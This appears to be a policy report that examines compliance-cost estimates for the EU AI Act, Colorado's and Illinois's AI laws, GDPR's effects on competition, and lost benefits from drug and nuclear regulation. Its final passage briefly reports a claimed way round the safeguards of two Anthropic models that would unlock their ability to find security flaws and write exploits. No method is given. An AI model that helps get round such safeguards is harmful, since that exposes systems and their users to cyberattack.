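Arguments about the EU's AI Act often cite two estimates, that compliance adds up to 17% to development costs and that it costs up to €400,000 for a system. Yew and colleagues cite both. The estimates come from Renda and colleagues, who calculated the cost of meeting requirements from a 2020 Commission discussion paper because the Act did not yet exist.

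For the first figure, they imagined an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They used the German government's standard tables to estimate the minutes each task would take, valued that time at €32 an hour, and added the cost of extra staff and purchases.

| Requirement | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Checking the training data | €2,763 |
| Keeping documents and records | €4,390 |
| Informing users and the people affected | €3,627 |
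| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Making the system accurate and robust | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277, or 17.2% of €170,000 |

The total applies to a firm that did none of this work before. Renda and colleagues cut the 2025 figure to €18,629, or 11%, to allow for existing practice and for firms learning over time. They estimated this allowance roughly, ranking industries by how much data they use and assuming that the best prepared could avoid half the cost.

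Other choices pushed the estimate down. Most experts at one of the study's workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The 17% also leaves out certification by an outside body, which would cost another €16,800 to €23,000. Adding that fee brings even the reduced figure to between 21% and 24% of the development cost. Many developers won't pay it, because the final Act lets them assess their own systems.

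The €400,000 figure reflects a company's first-year costs more than the cost of a single system. The estimate is for a firm of 100 people that launches one medical device and has no quality management system (a documented set of procedures for designing and checking products). Setting up such a system, having it audited and getting the device through review would cost €193,000 to €330,050. Upkeep adds €71,400 a year, bringing the first-year total to between €264,400 and €401,450. A second product would need only €13,000 to €37,500 of further paperwork and review.

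These numbers came from one expert, Koen Cobbaert of Philips, though six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop thought they were the most realistic. A firm that already had a quality system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 up front. Renda and colleagues left out the costs of outside lawyers and a later launch, either of which could raise the bill considerably.

### What happened to the figures afterwards

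The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, announced that it would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. That is 17% of the €182 billion total from Renda and colleagues' higher forecasts of European AI spending from 2021 to 2025. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led their study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which it assumed to be a tenth of the total, and that firms already do part of the work. Renda and colleagues forecast a cost of about €4.4 billion for the same five years, including certification.

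The one-tenth figure is also an assumption, as CEPS concedes. Ben Mueller, who wrote the center's study, says in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the central question in the debate is what fraction of systems counts as high-risk. His study included the cost of a quality system, which Commission staff called "misleading" because, they said, most companies that make AI systems already have one. The two sides disagreed about the second step of the count, and neither offered a survey of how many firms had such a system.

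The center also told small businesses to expect costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. According to Tech Monitor, the center defined small businesses as firms with up to 50 employees or €10 million of turnover. CEPS replied that the center had probably added two of CEPS's figures together, but Renda and colleagues give that total themselves, for a firm with 100 employees. Their range for a firm with 50 employees is €216,000 to €319,000.

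Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, concluded that the cost of compliance would cut the profits of a firm with €10 million of turnover and a 10% profit margin by 40%. That is about right for the first year if the firm sells a high-risk system and starts with no quality system. In the second year the same firm would pay €71,400, or 7% of its profits. A firm that sells no high-risk system would pay none of these costs.

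Researchers, including Yew and colleagues, have since repeated both figures without the conditions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) gives the 17% as a share of a system's "total expense", although Renda and colleagues calculated it as a share of development cost alone.

Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, a report on a small news site, attributes to the Commission a newer estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. That would be 14% to 24% on a €170,000 system, so it gives no reason to think the older estimate was far off.

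### Who produces the estimates

Many people who publish cost estimates want a particular answer. Trade associations gain from a high figure. *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), by the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, is based on nine firms and describes its numbers in the notes as "indicative only". The Commission had an interest in a low figure when it paid for a cost study of a law it wanted to propose. Officials also have to ask firms what compliance will cost, and firms that dislike a rule have reason to exaggerate.

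An accurate count of compliance costs can still leave out important effects of regulation. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises Renda and colleagues for counting only these costs. It lists effects they left out, including costs passed on to consumers, market uncertainty and any gain in consumer trust. A gain in trust would be a benefit, so not all the omitted effects are costs.

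Narrowing a rule can sharply lower the official estimate of its cost. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency estimated that a draft package of rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost about $3.5 billion in the first year. After businesses objected, the agency narrowed the rules in 2025 and lowered the estimate to about $1.2 billion. Its early draft covered tools that substantially help a person to decide, whereas the final rules on automated decisions cover only those that replace or largely replace human judgement. Much of the saving therefore came from regulating less, and a fair comparison of the two versions would also count the protection that people lost.

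### Forecasts against actual costs

The best-known check on forecasts of compliance costs concerns older industries. In 2000 Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson of Resources for the Future, an American research institute, compared the forecast costs of 28 rules, mainly on the environment and safety at work, with later assessments. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

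This is weaker support for regulation than it first appears. The three economists found that American regulators had underestimated the cost per unit, such as per tonne of pollution removed, about as often as they had overestimated it. Total costs were lower than forecast partly because the rules affected fewer firms than expected, or because some firms did not comply, so the benefits were probably smaller too. But rules that used economic incentives had consistently lower unit costs than forecast, and unexpected inventions seem to have been an important reason. If the same is true of AI regulation, cost forecasts are more likely to be too high for a tax or a tradable permit than for a list of required tasks.

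Privacy law is a closer comparison for AI, and its record is less reassuring. Renda and colleagues quote a 2013 forecast that EU data protection reform would cost an average small or medium-sized firm €3,000 to €7,200 a year. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, 51% said they had spent between €1,000 and €50,000 on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and 18% had spent more. Another survey, of firms in Dublin, found that nine in ten smaller firms had spent €5,000. The forecast was for yearly costs, while the surveys mostly measured spending on preparation, so they can't show whether the forecast was too low.

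*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) answers the cost argument by citing a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Abiri notes that much of the research on regulation and innovation comes from the environmental field. AI products change much faster than power stations, which could make compliance cheaper if firms automate the paperwork, or more expensive if they must repeat it for every version.

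### The gap in the evidence on frontier developers

There is very little public evidence of what frontier developers spend to comply with SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. The 17% figure can't be used to estimate these costs. Applied to a model that cost $1 billion to train, it would imply $170 million of compliance work a year. But more than a third of the €29,277 estimate behind it paid for 343 hours of labour, and those hours would not increase several thousandfold just because the computing bill did.

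As a rough calculation, a developer that employed 30 specialists full time on these laws at $500,000 each would spend $15 million a year. For a company with $20 billion of revenue, that is 0.075%, and part of it would pay for safety work the company already did. A 60-day delay at $5 million a day would cost $300 million, 20 times as much. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require no approval before release, so they impose little of the cost of delay. For bills that do require approval, an estimate that leaves out delay would omit most of the cost to developers.

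### The EU's postponement

Cost arguments have already changed the law in Europe. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reported that technology firms had lobbied Brussels for easier rules. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen denied that it was backing down and said it wanted standards and guidelines to be ready first.

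The delay became law on 27 July 2026, days before the duties were due to begin. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that delays in issuing standards and setting up national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". A standard sets out which tests will satisfy the law, so a firm without one has to guess and may have to redo the work when the standard appears. The lawyer Joerg Heidrich, quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the original date was practically impossible to meet.

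Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. These dates hold even if the standards are late again. The duties on general-purpose models, which apply to frontier developers, kept their original dates.

At Renda and colleagues' reduced figure of €18,629 a year, a 16-month delay saves about €25,000 per stand-alone system. The people these systems wrongly reject for a job or a loan lack the Act's protection for the same period, and some for longer. The duties apply to a system already on sale when they begin only if its design later changes significantly, so a firm that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can avoid them by leaving the design unchanged.

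The EU also lightened some duties permanently. Companies with fewer than 750 employees and limited turnover or assets can now use simplified documentation and quality systems previously reserved for smaller firms, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

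### Colorado's retreat

Colorado went further and repealed its law before it took effect. The state's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as those about jobs, housing and loans. Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank, estimated that the law's effects on human resources departments alone would eliminate 1,480 jobs and reduce output by $171 million in 2030. The lost output is about 0.03% of an economy that produces more than $500 billion a year. The James Madison Institute, which campaigns against such laws, put the cost of similar rules in Florida at $38 billion. That figure counts lost growth across the whole economy, so it is hard to compare with Colorado's figure of $5 million a year, which covers only state administration.

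Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing And Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* attributes the change to worries about overregulation, reinforced by the EU's delay and pressure from the Trump administration.

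Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that the state dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme, the annual impact assessment and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. Companies must now tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision, explain a bad outcome within 30 days, and let them correct their data and ask for a human review.

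The saving may be smaller than that list suggests. Mondaq expects many companies to keep their risk programmes because they can still face discrimination claims and will want to show that they took care. Under the second step of the count, removing a duty saves only the work that firms then stop doing. The new law also drops the old exemption for small businesses, so some firms will pay more than before.

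The cost of a human review now affects whether a company must provide one. A company can refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable, and cost is one of the factors under the rules, but the company must support a refusal with specific evidence. Suppose a review costs a lender $50 and has a 5% chance of correcting a mistake that cost the applicant $5,000. The review is worth $250 on average to the applicant, but the lender pays for it and may gain nothing, so the lender has a reason to find reviews unreasonable.

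Colorado's law department drafted these rules without publishing a quantitative analysis of their cost to businesses, as Crenshaw (2026) complained on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The Chamber lobbies for those businesses, but its complaint was reasonable, and a published figure would also have given the public a number to check.

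The department adopted the final rules on 19 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI, which is challenging the law in federal court, has 28 days from the rules' adoption to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

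## Checking for effects on competition

Compliance costs can also change which firms stay in a market. If a rule drives out small firms, those that remain may raise prices or care less about quality. Firms' compliance budgets don't include this cost to customers.

Fixed compliance costs weaken competition directly, because they take up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Customers can add to the effect. For example, a hospital that cannot judge whether its software suppliers obey the law may choose the best-known one to be safe. Established firms can also afford to send staff to hearings and drafting committees, where they can ask for requirements they already meet.

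Economists have measured these effects most thoroughly for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Since 25 May 2018, it has given people rights over their personal data and made firms justify collecting it. Firms that break the rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

### Apps and web suppliers after GDPR

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps leaving the store rose from about 100,000 a quarter to 600,000 in the quarter when GDPR took effect. Over a third of all apps disappeared around that time, but these accounted for only about 3% of use. Apps that asked for sensitive information, such as a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as other apps (30%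 against 16%). If the apps that asked for this information made their money from data that people did not know they were giving up, their closure is an intended effect of charging for an external cost.

The fall in new apps matters more for consumers. After GDPR, 47% fewer apps entered the store. Suppose developers would have launched 100 apps, of which five would become popular. If they knew which five, a law that halved launches would do consumers little harm. If they had no idea, it would remove two or three of the five. Janßen and colleagues found something close to the second case, since the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. They estimate that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

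Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group to compare with, because GDPR applies so widely outside Europe. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers left Google's store, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Google was also removing old and low-quality apps at around the same time, and Apple's store lost far fewer apps. The exits are therefore weak evidence against GDPR. The evidence on entry is stronger, because the number of new apps fell by about half in Apple's store too. Of 650 German developers who answered a survey, one in 11 said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. That share is much smaller than the fall in new apps, but the survey missed developers who had already given up.

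Websites are an example of how customers can favour large suppliers. Most sites use outside companies, called vendors, to sell advertising, count visitors or show videos. For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) scanned more than 27,000 leading websites throughout 2018, appearing to each site as a French visitor, and recorded the vendors each used. A week after GDPR took effect, sites had cut their links to vendors by 15%, and the vendor market had become 17% more concentrated.

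Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. Four vendors with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 3,000. If websites stop using the smallest, the other three have shares of about 44%, 33% and 22%, and the score rises 19% to about 3,580, although none of them has gained a customer. Concentration rose in a similar way in 2018, when websites dropped many vendors but were more likely to keep Google and Facebook. Without those two companies, concentration would have fallen slightly. It rose about as much on sites that asked visitors for consent as on sites that did not, so the increase seems to have come from the websites' choices rather than their visitors'. The websites may have thought the large vendors were better or legally safer.

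Both changes had faded by the end of the year, except in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely. There, sites still had 6% fewer links than before GDPR, and the market was 6% more concentrated. Regulators fined no one in this industry until late 2020, so websites had little reason to keep complying. In the review *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, Johnson (2022) reports that both effects returned around later events, including a deadline the French regulator set for April 2021, which suggests they depend on enforcement. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, which followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that most vendors lost market share while Google gained.

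### Investment and the use of data

New firms also need investors. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) first compared venture deals in the EU with those elsewhere in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*. According to Johnson's review, they later found that the number of EU deals fell by 26% relative to the United States. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published paper, reports the largest effects for newer firms, firms that rely on data and firms that sell to consumers.

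Such a comparison can exaggerate the loss, because investment can move from one region to the other. Suppose Europe and the United States each have 100 deals a year, and GDPR moves ten from Europe to America. European deals have fallen by 10%, but they are now 18% below the American total of 110. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that do not. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19% in relative terms. Young European companies thus lost some access to experienced foreign investors as well as to money.

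GDPR had a much milder effect on ordinary firms. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a cloud-computing provider to compare firms operating only in the EU with similar American firms. Two years after GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing. They behaved as if data had become 22% more expensive, though the increase was smaller for larger firms. Data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. The study leaves out multinationals, so it cannot show whether companies such as Google gained an advantage over smaller rivals.

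### The privacy gains

A fair judgment of GDPR also has to count its effects on privacy, which it was meant to protect. A firm that stores less data exposes less in a break-in. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% before GDPR to 44% afterwards, though it was already declining. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, reports that sites carried fewer trackers and fewer companies matched their records of the same user, but that the tracking industry's structure changed little.

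Few researchers have estimated the monetary value of these gains. In one survey that Johnson cites, Polish students said before GDPR took effect that they would pay an average of €6.50 a month for its new rights. If all 450 million or so people in the EU valued them as highly, the total would be about €35 billion a year. Demirer and colleagues estimate that GDPR adds €18.1 billion a year to production costs in the industries they studied. The comparison is very rough, because students are not typical, people often say they would pay more than they do, and the cost figure leaves out lost innovation. Still, it shows that the measured costs are not enough to judge whether GDPR was worth having.

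Not every study finds harm. *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2026) found that European news sites survived at the same rate as American ones and kept up with them in publishing content. Most studies find that smaller firms suffered more, but in a 2018 survey of German firms, which Johnson also cites, larger firms seemed more likely than small ones to report that data protection law affected their innovation, whether it helped or hindered.

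### What carries over to frontier AI

Compliance is a small part of the cost of competing with OpenAI or Google. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, cite an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4 costs over $100 million, and newer models can cost far more. The earlier rough figure of $15 million a year for complying with the state laws and the EU's code would be 2.5% of revenue for a developer earning $600 million, which would spend much more on chips. Developers whose revenue is below California's and New York's thresholds are exempt from most of those states' duties.

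Other rules could keep newcomers out. For example, a start-up that spends $3 million a day on staff and computing and has no product on sale would spend $180 million during a 60-day wait for approval of its first model, while an established rival could cover its spending from sales of its previous model. Compulsory insurance against very large accidents would be a similar barrier. But a rule that slows only the leaders could help competition. Amodei's plan includes a wait before a company uses a much more capable model to build the next one, which would give followers time to catch up.

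GDPR is a closer comparison for the many firms that build products on other companies' models. These firms are often small, and their customers, such as banks and hospitals, have reason to prefer suppliers that look safe. Foreign firms may be especially cautious. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of EU visitors cut more vendors than sites with a large share, perhaps because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue, as the AI Act's fines do. A company that earns €1 billion worldwide and €10 million in the EU could face a fine of €30 million, three times its European revenue, and might prefer to leave the EU market.

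### Who gains along the supply chain

Rules for one part of the AI industry can shift profits in another. Qian and colleagues model a company that owns a large AI model and two competing firms that adapt it, as the legal software companies Harvey and Thomson Reuters do with OpenAI's models. The two firms pay the owner to fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data, and pay again each time their customers use it.

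In this market, lower prices can reduce quality. Suppose a firm charges $100 a month for a legal assistant that costs it $60 a month per customer to provide. Spending $30,000 a month on fine-tuning would attract 1,000 more customers, who would bring in $40,000 a month after the cost of serving them, so the firm does it. If a rule that makes prices easier to compare pushes the price down to $80, those customers would bring in only $20,000, less than the cost of the fine-tuning, and the firm stops improving the product.

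Qian and colleagues find that the best policy depends on costs:

- Measures that increase price competition help consumers only when computing or preparing the data is expensive.
- Subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low. As chips become cheaper, a government might therefore need to switch from the first policy to the second.
- Measures that increase competition on quality, such as a ban on exaggerated claims, always help consumers. They also raise the model owner's profits and lower those of the two firms that adapt the model.

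The last result matters most here, because a rule can be good for consumers and still move money to the largest company in the chain. But the model does not cover safety rules, and because it includes only one owner, it cannot show whether a rule would drive other owners out.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire their own regulation and run it for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $10 a year and splits the $1 billion equally among five firms, each firm gains $200 million a year and will lobby hard to keep the rule, while hardly any customer will spend time opposing it to save $10.

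*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds an "uncomfortable fit" between Stigler's theory of regulatory capture and GDPR, because a law written to protect people's rights burdened small firms most. It adds that firms lobby against costs in their accounts, while nobody lobbies for benefits that no accounts record. But a law can help large firms even if they did not shape it. Johnson reports that by September 2022 the seven largest GDPR fines had all gone to Amazon, Meta and Google. That would be unexpected from a regulator captured by large firms.

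David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. On this view, Anthropic wants rules that it can afford to follow but its future rivals cannot. Anthropic certainly has an interest in such rules, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also backed Amodei's call in September for a slowdown, as Stigler would expect of leading companies.

Amodei's defenders can point out that the plan would apply only to frontier companies, slow Anthropic itself, keep companies open to lawsuits and let states pass stricter laws, so capturing one federal agency would not be enough. The weaker draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October is better evidence for Sacks, because critics thought it might make dangerous releases harder to stop. A captured rule may be a weak one that protects companies from something stricter. On AI, companies have more often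 pushed for weaker rules, as when technology firms lobbied Brussels.

Leaving AI without written rules does not prevent capture either. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models in June, the matter was settled in private negotiations, and outsiders had little chance to see what each side got. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) argues that governments compete through their AI rules and that companies exploit that competition, sometimes by trying to capture the rules. If every country has its own rules, companies can move to the most lenient country. A common rule would prevent that, but it would also let lobbyists focus on a single target.

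### Whether governments would do better than companies

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok makes a broader claim, that governments are bad at correcting external costs even when no company has captured them. He gives three reasons:

- **Short horizons.** Politicians face elections every few years, while the worst harm from AI may come later and fall mostly on other countries. A government that counted only American lives would ignore about 96% of the deaths in a worldwide catastrophe.
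- **Military rivalry.** Governments want powerful AI for their own armed forces, so they have reasons to speed up the most dangerous work.
- **Favours to organised groups.** Small groups with a lot at stake win exemptions and subsidies at everyone else's expense.

Tabarrok expects government involvement to make AI more dangerous and less useful. Earlier cases give his view some support. American officials once cut their estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide, largely by leaving out harm abroad. Europe gave industry free emissions permits, and Virginia kept its tax exemption for data-centre equipment.

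The best answer is that companies, which would otherwise make the decisions, have the same faults to a greater degree. A developer counts the losses of its own staff and owners, whereas even a selfish American government would count those of the whole American population. The earlier estimate of $34 billion for a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction included only Americans, so that government would have a reason to act even if it did not care about foreigners or future generations.

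Governments have also corrected a long-term, worldwide external cost before, if imperfectly, as the EU did with its carbon price.

Another reply is that much of what Tabarrok says about officials is right and can help in choosing between instruments. Officials can hand out favours most easily when they decide case by case, so his argument is stronger against prior approval than against liability, which judges and juries apply. But liability is also open to political favours, since Congress capped it for nuclear power.

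Military rivalry is the hardest point to answer. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and no rule for private developers would stop a government from building dangerous AI itself. Only agreements between governments could do that. Rules for companies could still reduce the risk that companies create, unless officials enforce them leniently against a developer because their own armed forces depend on its models.

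### Signs to watch for

Officials can check for most of these effects by collecting a few figures.

| Sign | What to find out | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exits | How many customers the departing firms had, and how risky their products were | Many firms may leave with little effect, as most of the departing apps did |
| Entry | How many firms start up and raise money, before and after the rule and in places it does not reach | Firms that move elsewhere widen the gap twice |
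| Exemptions claimed | How many firms stay just under a threshold or say their work is research | Some firms really are small or do research |
| Who drafted the standard | Who employed the drafters, and which requirements their employers already met | Most people with the right expertise work for developers |

The figures on entry are useful only if someone starts collecting them before the rule applies. Colorado's law on automated decisions and New York's RAISE Act both take effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado's law also covers small firms, and many states have no such law, so researchers who start collecting now could have a better comparison group than most GDPR studies had.

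## Checking for lost benefits and displaced risk

A rule can have external costs of its own. A patient may die waiting for a drug that a regulator is still reviewing, and people who live near a coal-fired power station breathe more smoke when the government closes a nuclear one. Neither harm appears in the accounts of the firms that obey the rule or in the budget of the agency that enforces it. If a rule prevents $10 million of harm, costs firms $2 million to obey and causes $9 million of harm to other people, society is $1 million worse off. Leaving out the harm to other people would make the rule look like a gain of $8 million.

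### Two mistakes in approving medicines

A drug regulator can approve a drug that is useless or harmful, or it can delay or reject one that works. Everyone can see the patients injured by the first mistake, but deaths from the second look like ordinary deaths from the disease, because nobody can tell which patients the missing drug would have saved. A regulator that wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to be too strict.

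Congress tightened American drug law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Drug companies already had to show that a new drug was safe. Now they also had to prove that it worked, and a drug could no longer go on sale just because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not objected in time.

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of this law in 1973. He used the earlier size of the drug market to predict how many new drugs companies would have launched without it. Launches fell from an average of about 40 a year before the law to about 16 afterwards, while his prediction stayed close to the old level. He estimated the value of the missing drugs from the demand for the drugs that were launched, then subtracted what patients saved by not buying useless ones. The losses were much larger than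 the savings, and he estimated that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5–10% tax on all prescription drugs.

Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins disputed Peltzman's method in a comment two years later. Demand is an unreliable guide to a drug's value, because patients and doctors often cannot tell whether the drug works. Peltzman found little sign that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market. But when the FDA reviewed 3,443 products that had gone on sale before the law, it judged 1,051 of them ineffective.

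The law was also only one reason launches fell. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the American figure would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law still roughly halved it.

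How much patients lose depends on how strict the test is. The FDA usually wants trial results that a useless drug would produce by luck no more than 2.5% of the time. Suppose 80 drugs enter trials and half of them work. In a trial of typical size, the 2.5% limit lets through one of the 40 useless drugs and rejects eight of the 40 good ones. With a 20% limit, the same trial would let through eight useless drugs and reject one good one. Which limit is better depends on the disease:

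| | Fatal disease with no treatment | Milder disease with good treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of rejecting a good drug | $1bn | $0.3bn |
| Cost of allowing a useless one | $0.2bn | $0.5bn |
| Total cost of mistakes, 2.5% limit | $8.2bn | $2.9bn |
| Total cost of mistakes, 20% limit | $2.6bn | $4.3bn |

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat did a fuller version of this calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases, using US data on deaths and disability. For pancreatic cancer, the best limit was between 24% and 28%, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual limit was too lax. These figures depend on how heavily the calculation weighs side effects against the disease, but they show that a single standard can be too strict for some diseases and too lax for others.

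A waiting period for AI models raises the same problem. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a year, and the law makes it wait 60 days. About 164 people would die because of the wait. The wait is still worth having if it lowers the chance of an accident that kills a million people by more than about 1 in 6,000. A wait for a model with no dangerous abilities could not meet that test, which is an argument for basing the length of the wait on what a model can do. Researchers could detect losses of this kind by looking for products that people in other countries get earlier, as British patients often did after 1962.

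### Germany's nuclear phase-out

Closing a dangerous plant removes one risk, but people still need the electricity it produced. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and two more by 2017. To estimate the consequences, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning program on hourly records of demand, weather, fuel prices and power stations' output. They then used it to predict how much each station would have produced with and without the closures.

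The phase-out cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 of these, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3. Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion came from more than 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution, valued at $7.9 million each. The phase-out also added 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, which they priced at $50 a tonne, or $1.8 billion. The carbon cost may be too high, because the power stations needed permits under the EU's emissions cap, so some of the extra emissions may have displaced emissions elsewhere.

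The number of deaths is uncertain too. When the three economists used readings from pollution monitors near the power stations instead of reported emissions, their estimate of the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion. They prefer the higher figure because it covers more pollutants. The version later published in a journal, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), puts the total cost lower, at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

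Even the lowest cost estimate is hard to justify by the accidents avoided. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years. At $12 billion a year, closing ten reactors is worth the cost only if it prevents an accident of that size every 28 to 63 years. At €3 billion, it must prevent one every century or two. The world's reactors have had two such accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, so ten average reactors would have one about every thousand years. This comparison leaves out the cost of storing waste and the value people place on not living in fear, but those would have to be very large to justify the closures.

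The phase-out nevertheless stayed popular, with 81% of Germans in favour in a 2015 survey. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that this is because a nuclear accident is easy to picture, while nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station. Some polluters also gained, with operating profits rising by 17% at power stations that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, and by 64% at those that burn hard coal. To spot displaced risk early, officials could have monitored the output and emissions of power stations outside the phase-out.

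Rules can have the same effect without closing anything, if they make new reactors too expensive to build. American companies almost stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s, even though Congress had capped their liability. Safety rules seem to explain only part of the rise in building costs. Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues (2020) found that more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from work outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising labour. The effect of safety rules is hard to separate out, though, because inspections and design changes during construction also add to supervision. The cost of the containment building, the shell meant to hold in radiation, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules were only one of the causes. But strict safety standards need not make reactors more expensive every year. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and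 Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that building costs fell over time in South Korea.

### Illinois and the hiring algorithms

Firms can also withdraw a useful product out of caution, without being ordered to. Fryer claims that companies dropped fairer hiring algorithms, but in the opening of his article he doesn't give any data, say how many companies did so, or tie them to Illinois, whose ban on discriminatory AI in employment took effect on 1 January 2026. The claim has still spread as a finding about Illinois. That link comes from aritang (2026), who wrote in a blog summary that firms were scrapping the algorithms after the ban.

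Independent evidence supports the first half of the claim, that algorithms can choose better than people. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that began using a computer-scored test to hire service workers. New employees stayed about 15% longer than those hired before the test, and the more often managers overruled the test, the worse their hires were. But this is evidence of how well workers suited the job, and it does not show that the test treated groups more fairly.

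The second half, that the law made firms give up the algorithms, is supported only by Fryer's word. It is plausible because the law is broad. According to slides from the Illinois Human Rights Commission (2026), it covers any machine-based system that infers outputs from inputs, and firms with even one employee in the state for 20 weeks a year. According to the law firm Seyfarth, draft rules that the state has temporarily withdrawn would have included AI that plays only a peripheral part in a decision. A company that saves $200,000 a year with an algorithm will drop it if it sees a 1% chance of a $30 million judgment. That calculation leaves out the loss to applicants whom the algorithm would have chosen.

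A researcher could test the claim by comparing employers in Illinois and neighbouring states, before and after January 2026, on how many use such tools and whom they hire. A fall in use would not be enough to prove Fryer right, because some employers may have dropped biased algorithms, as the law intended.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another American company had reportedly warned officials of a way round the safeguards that could give users the models' full ability to find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans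 at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

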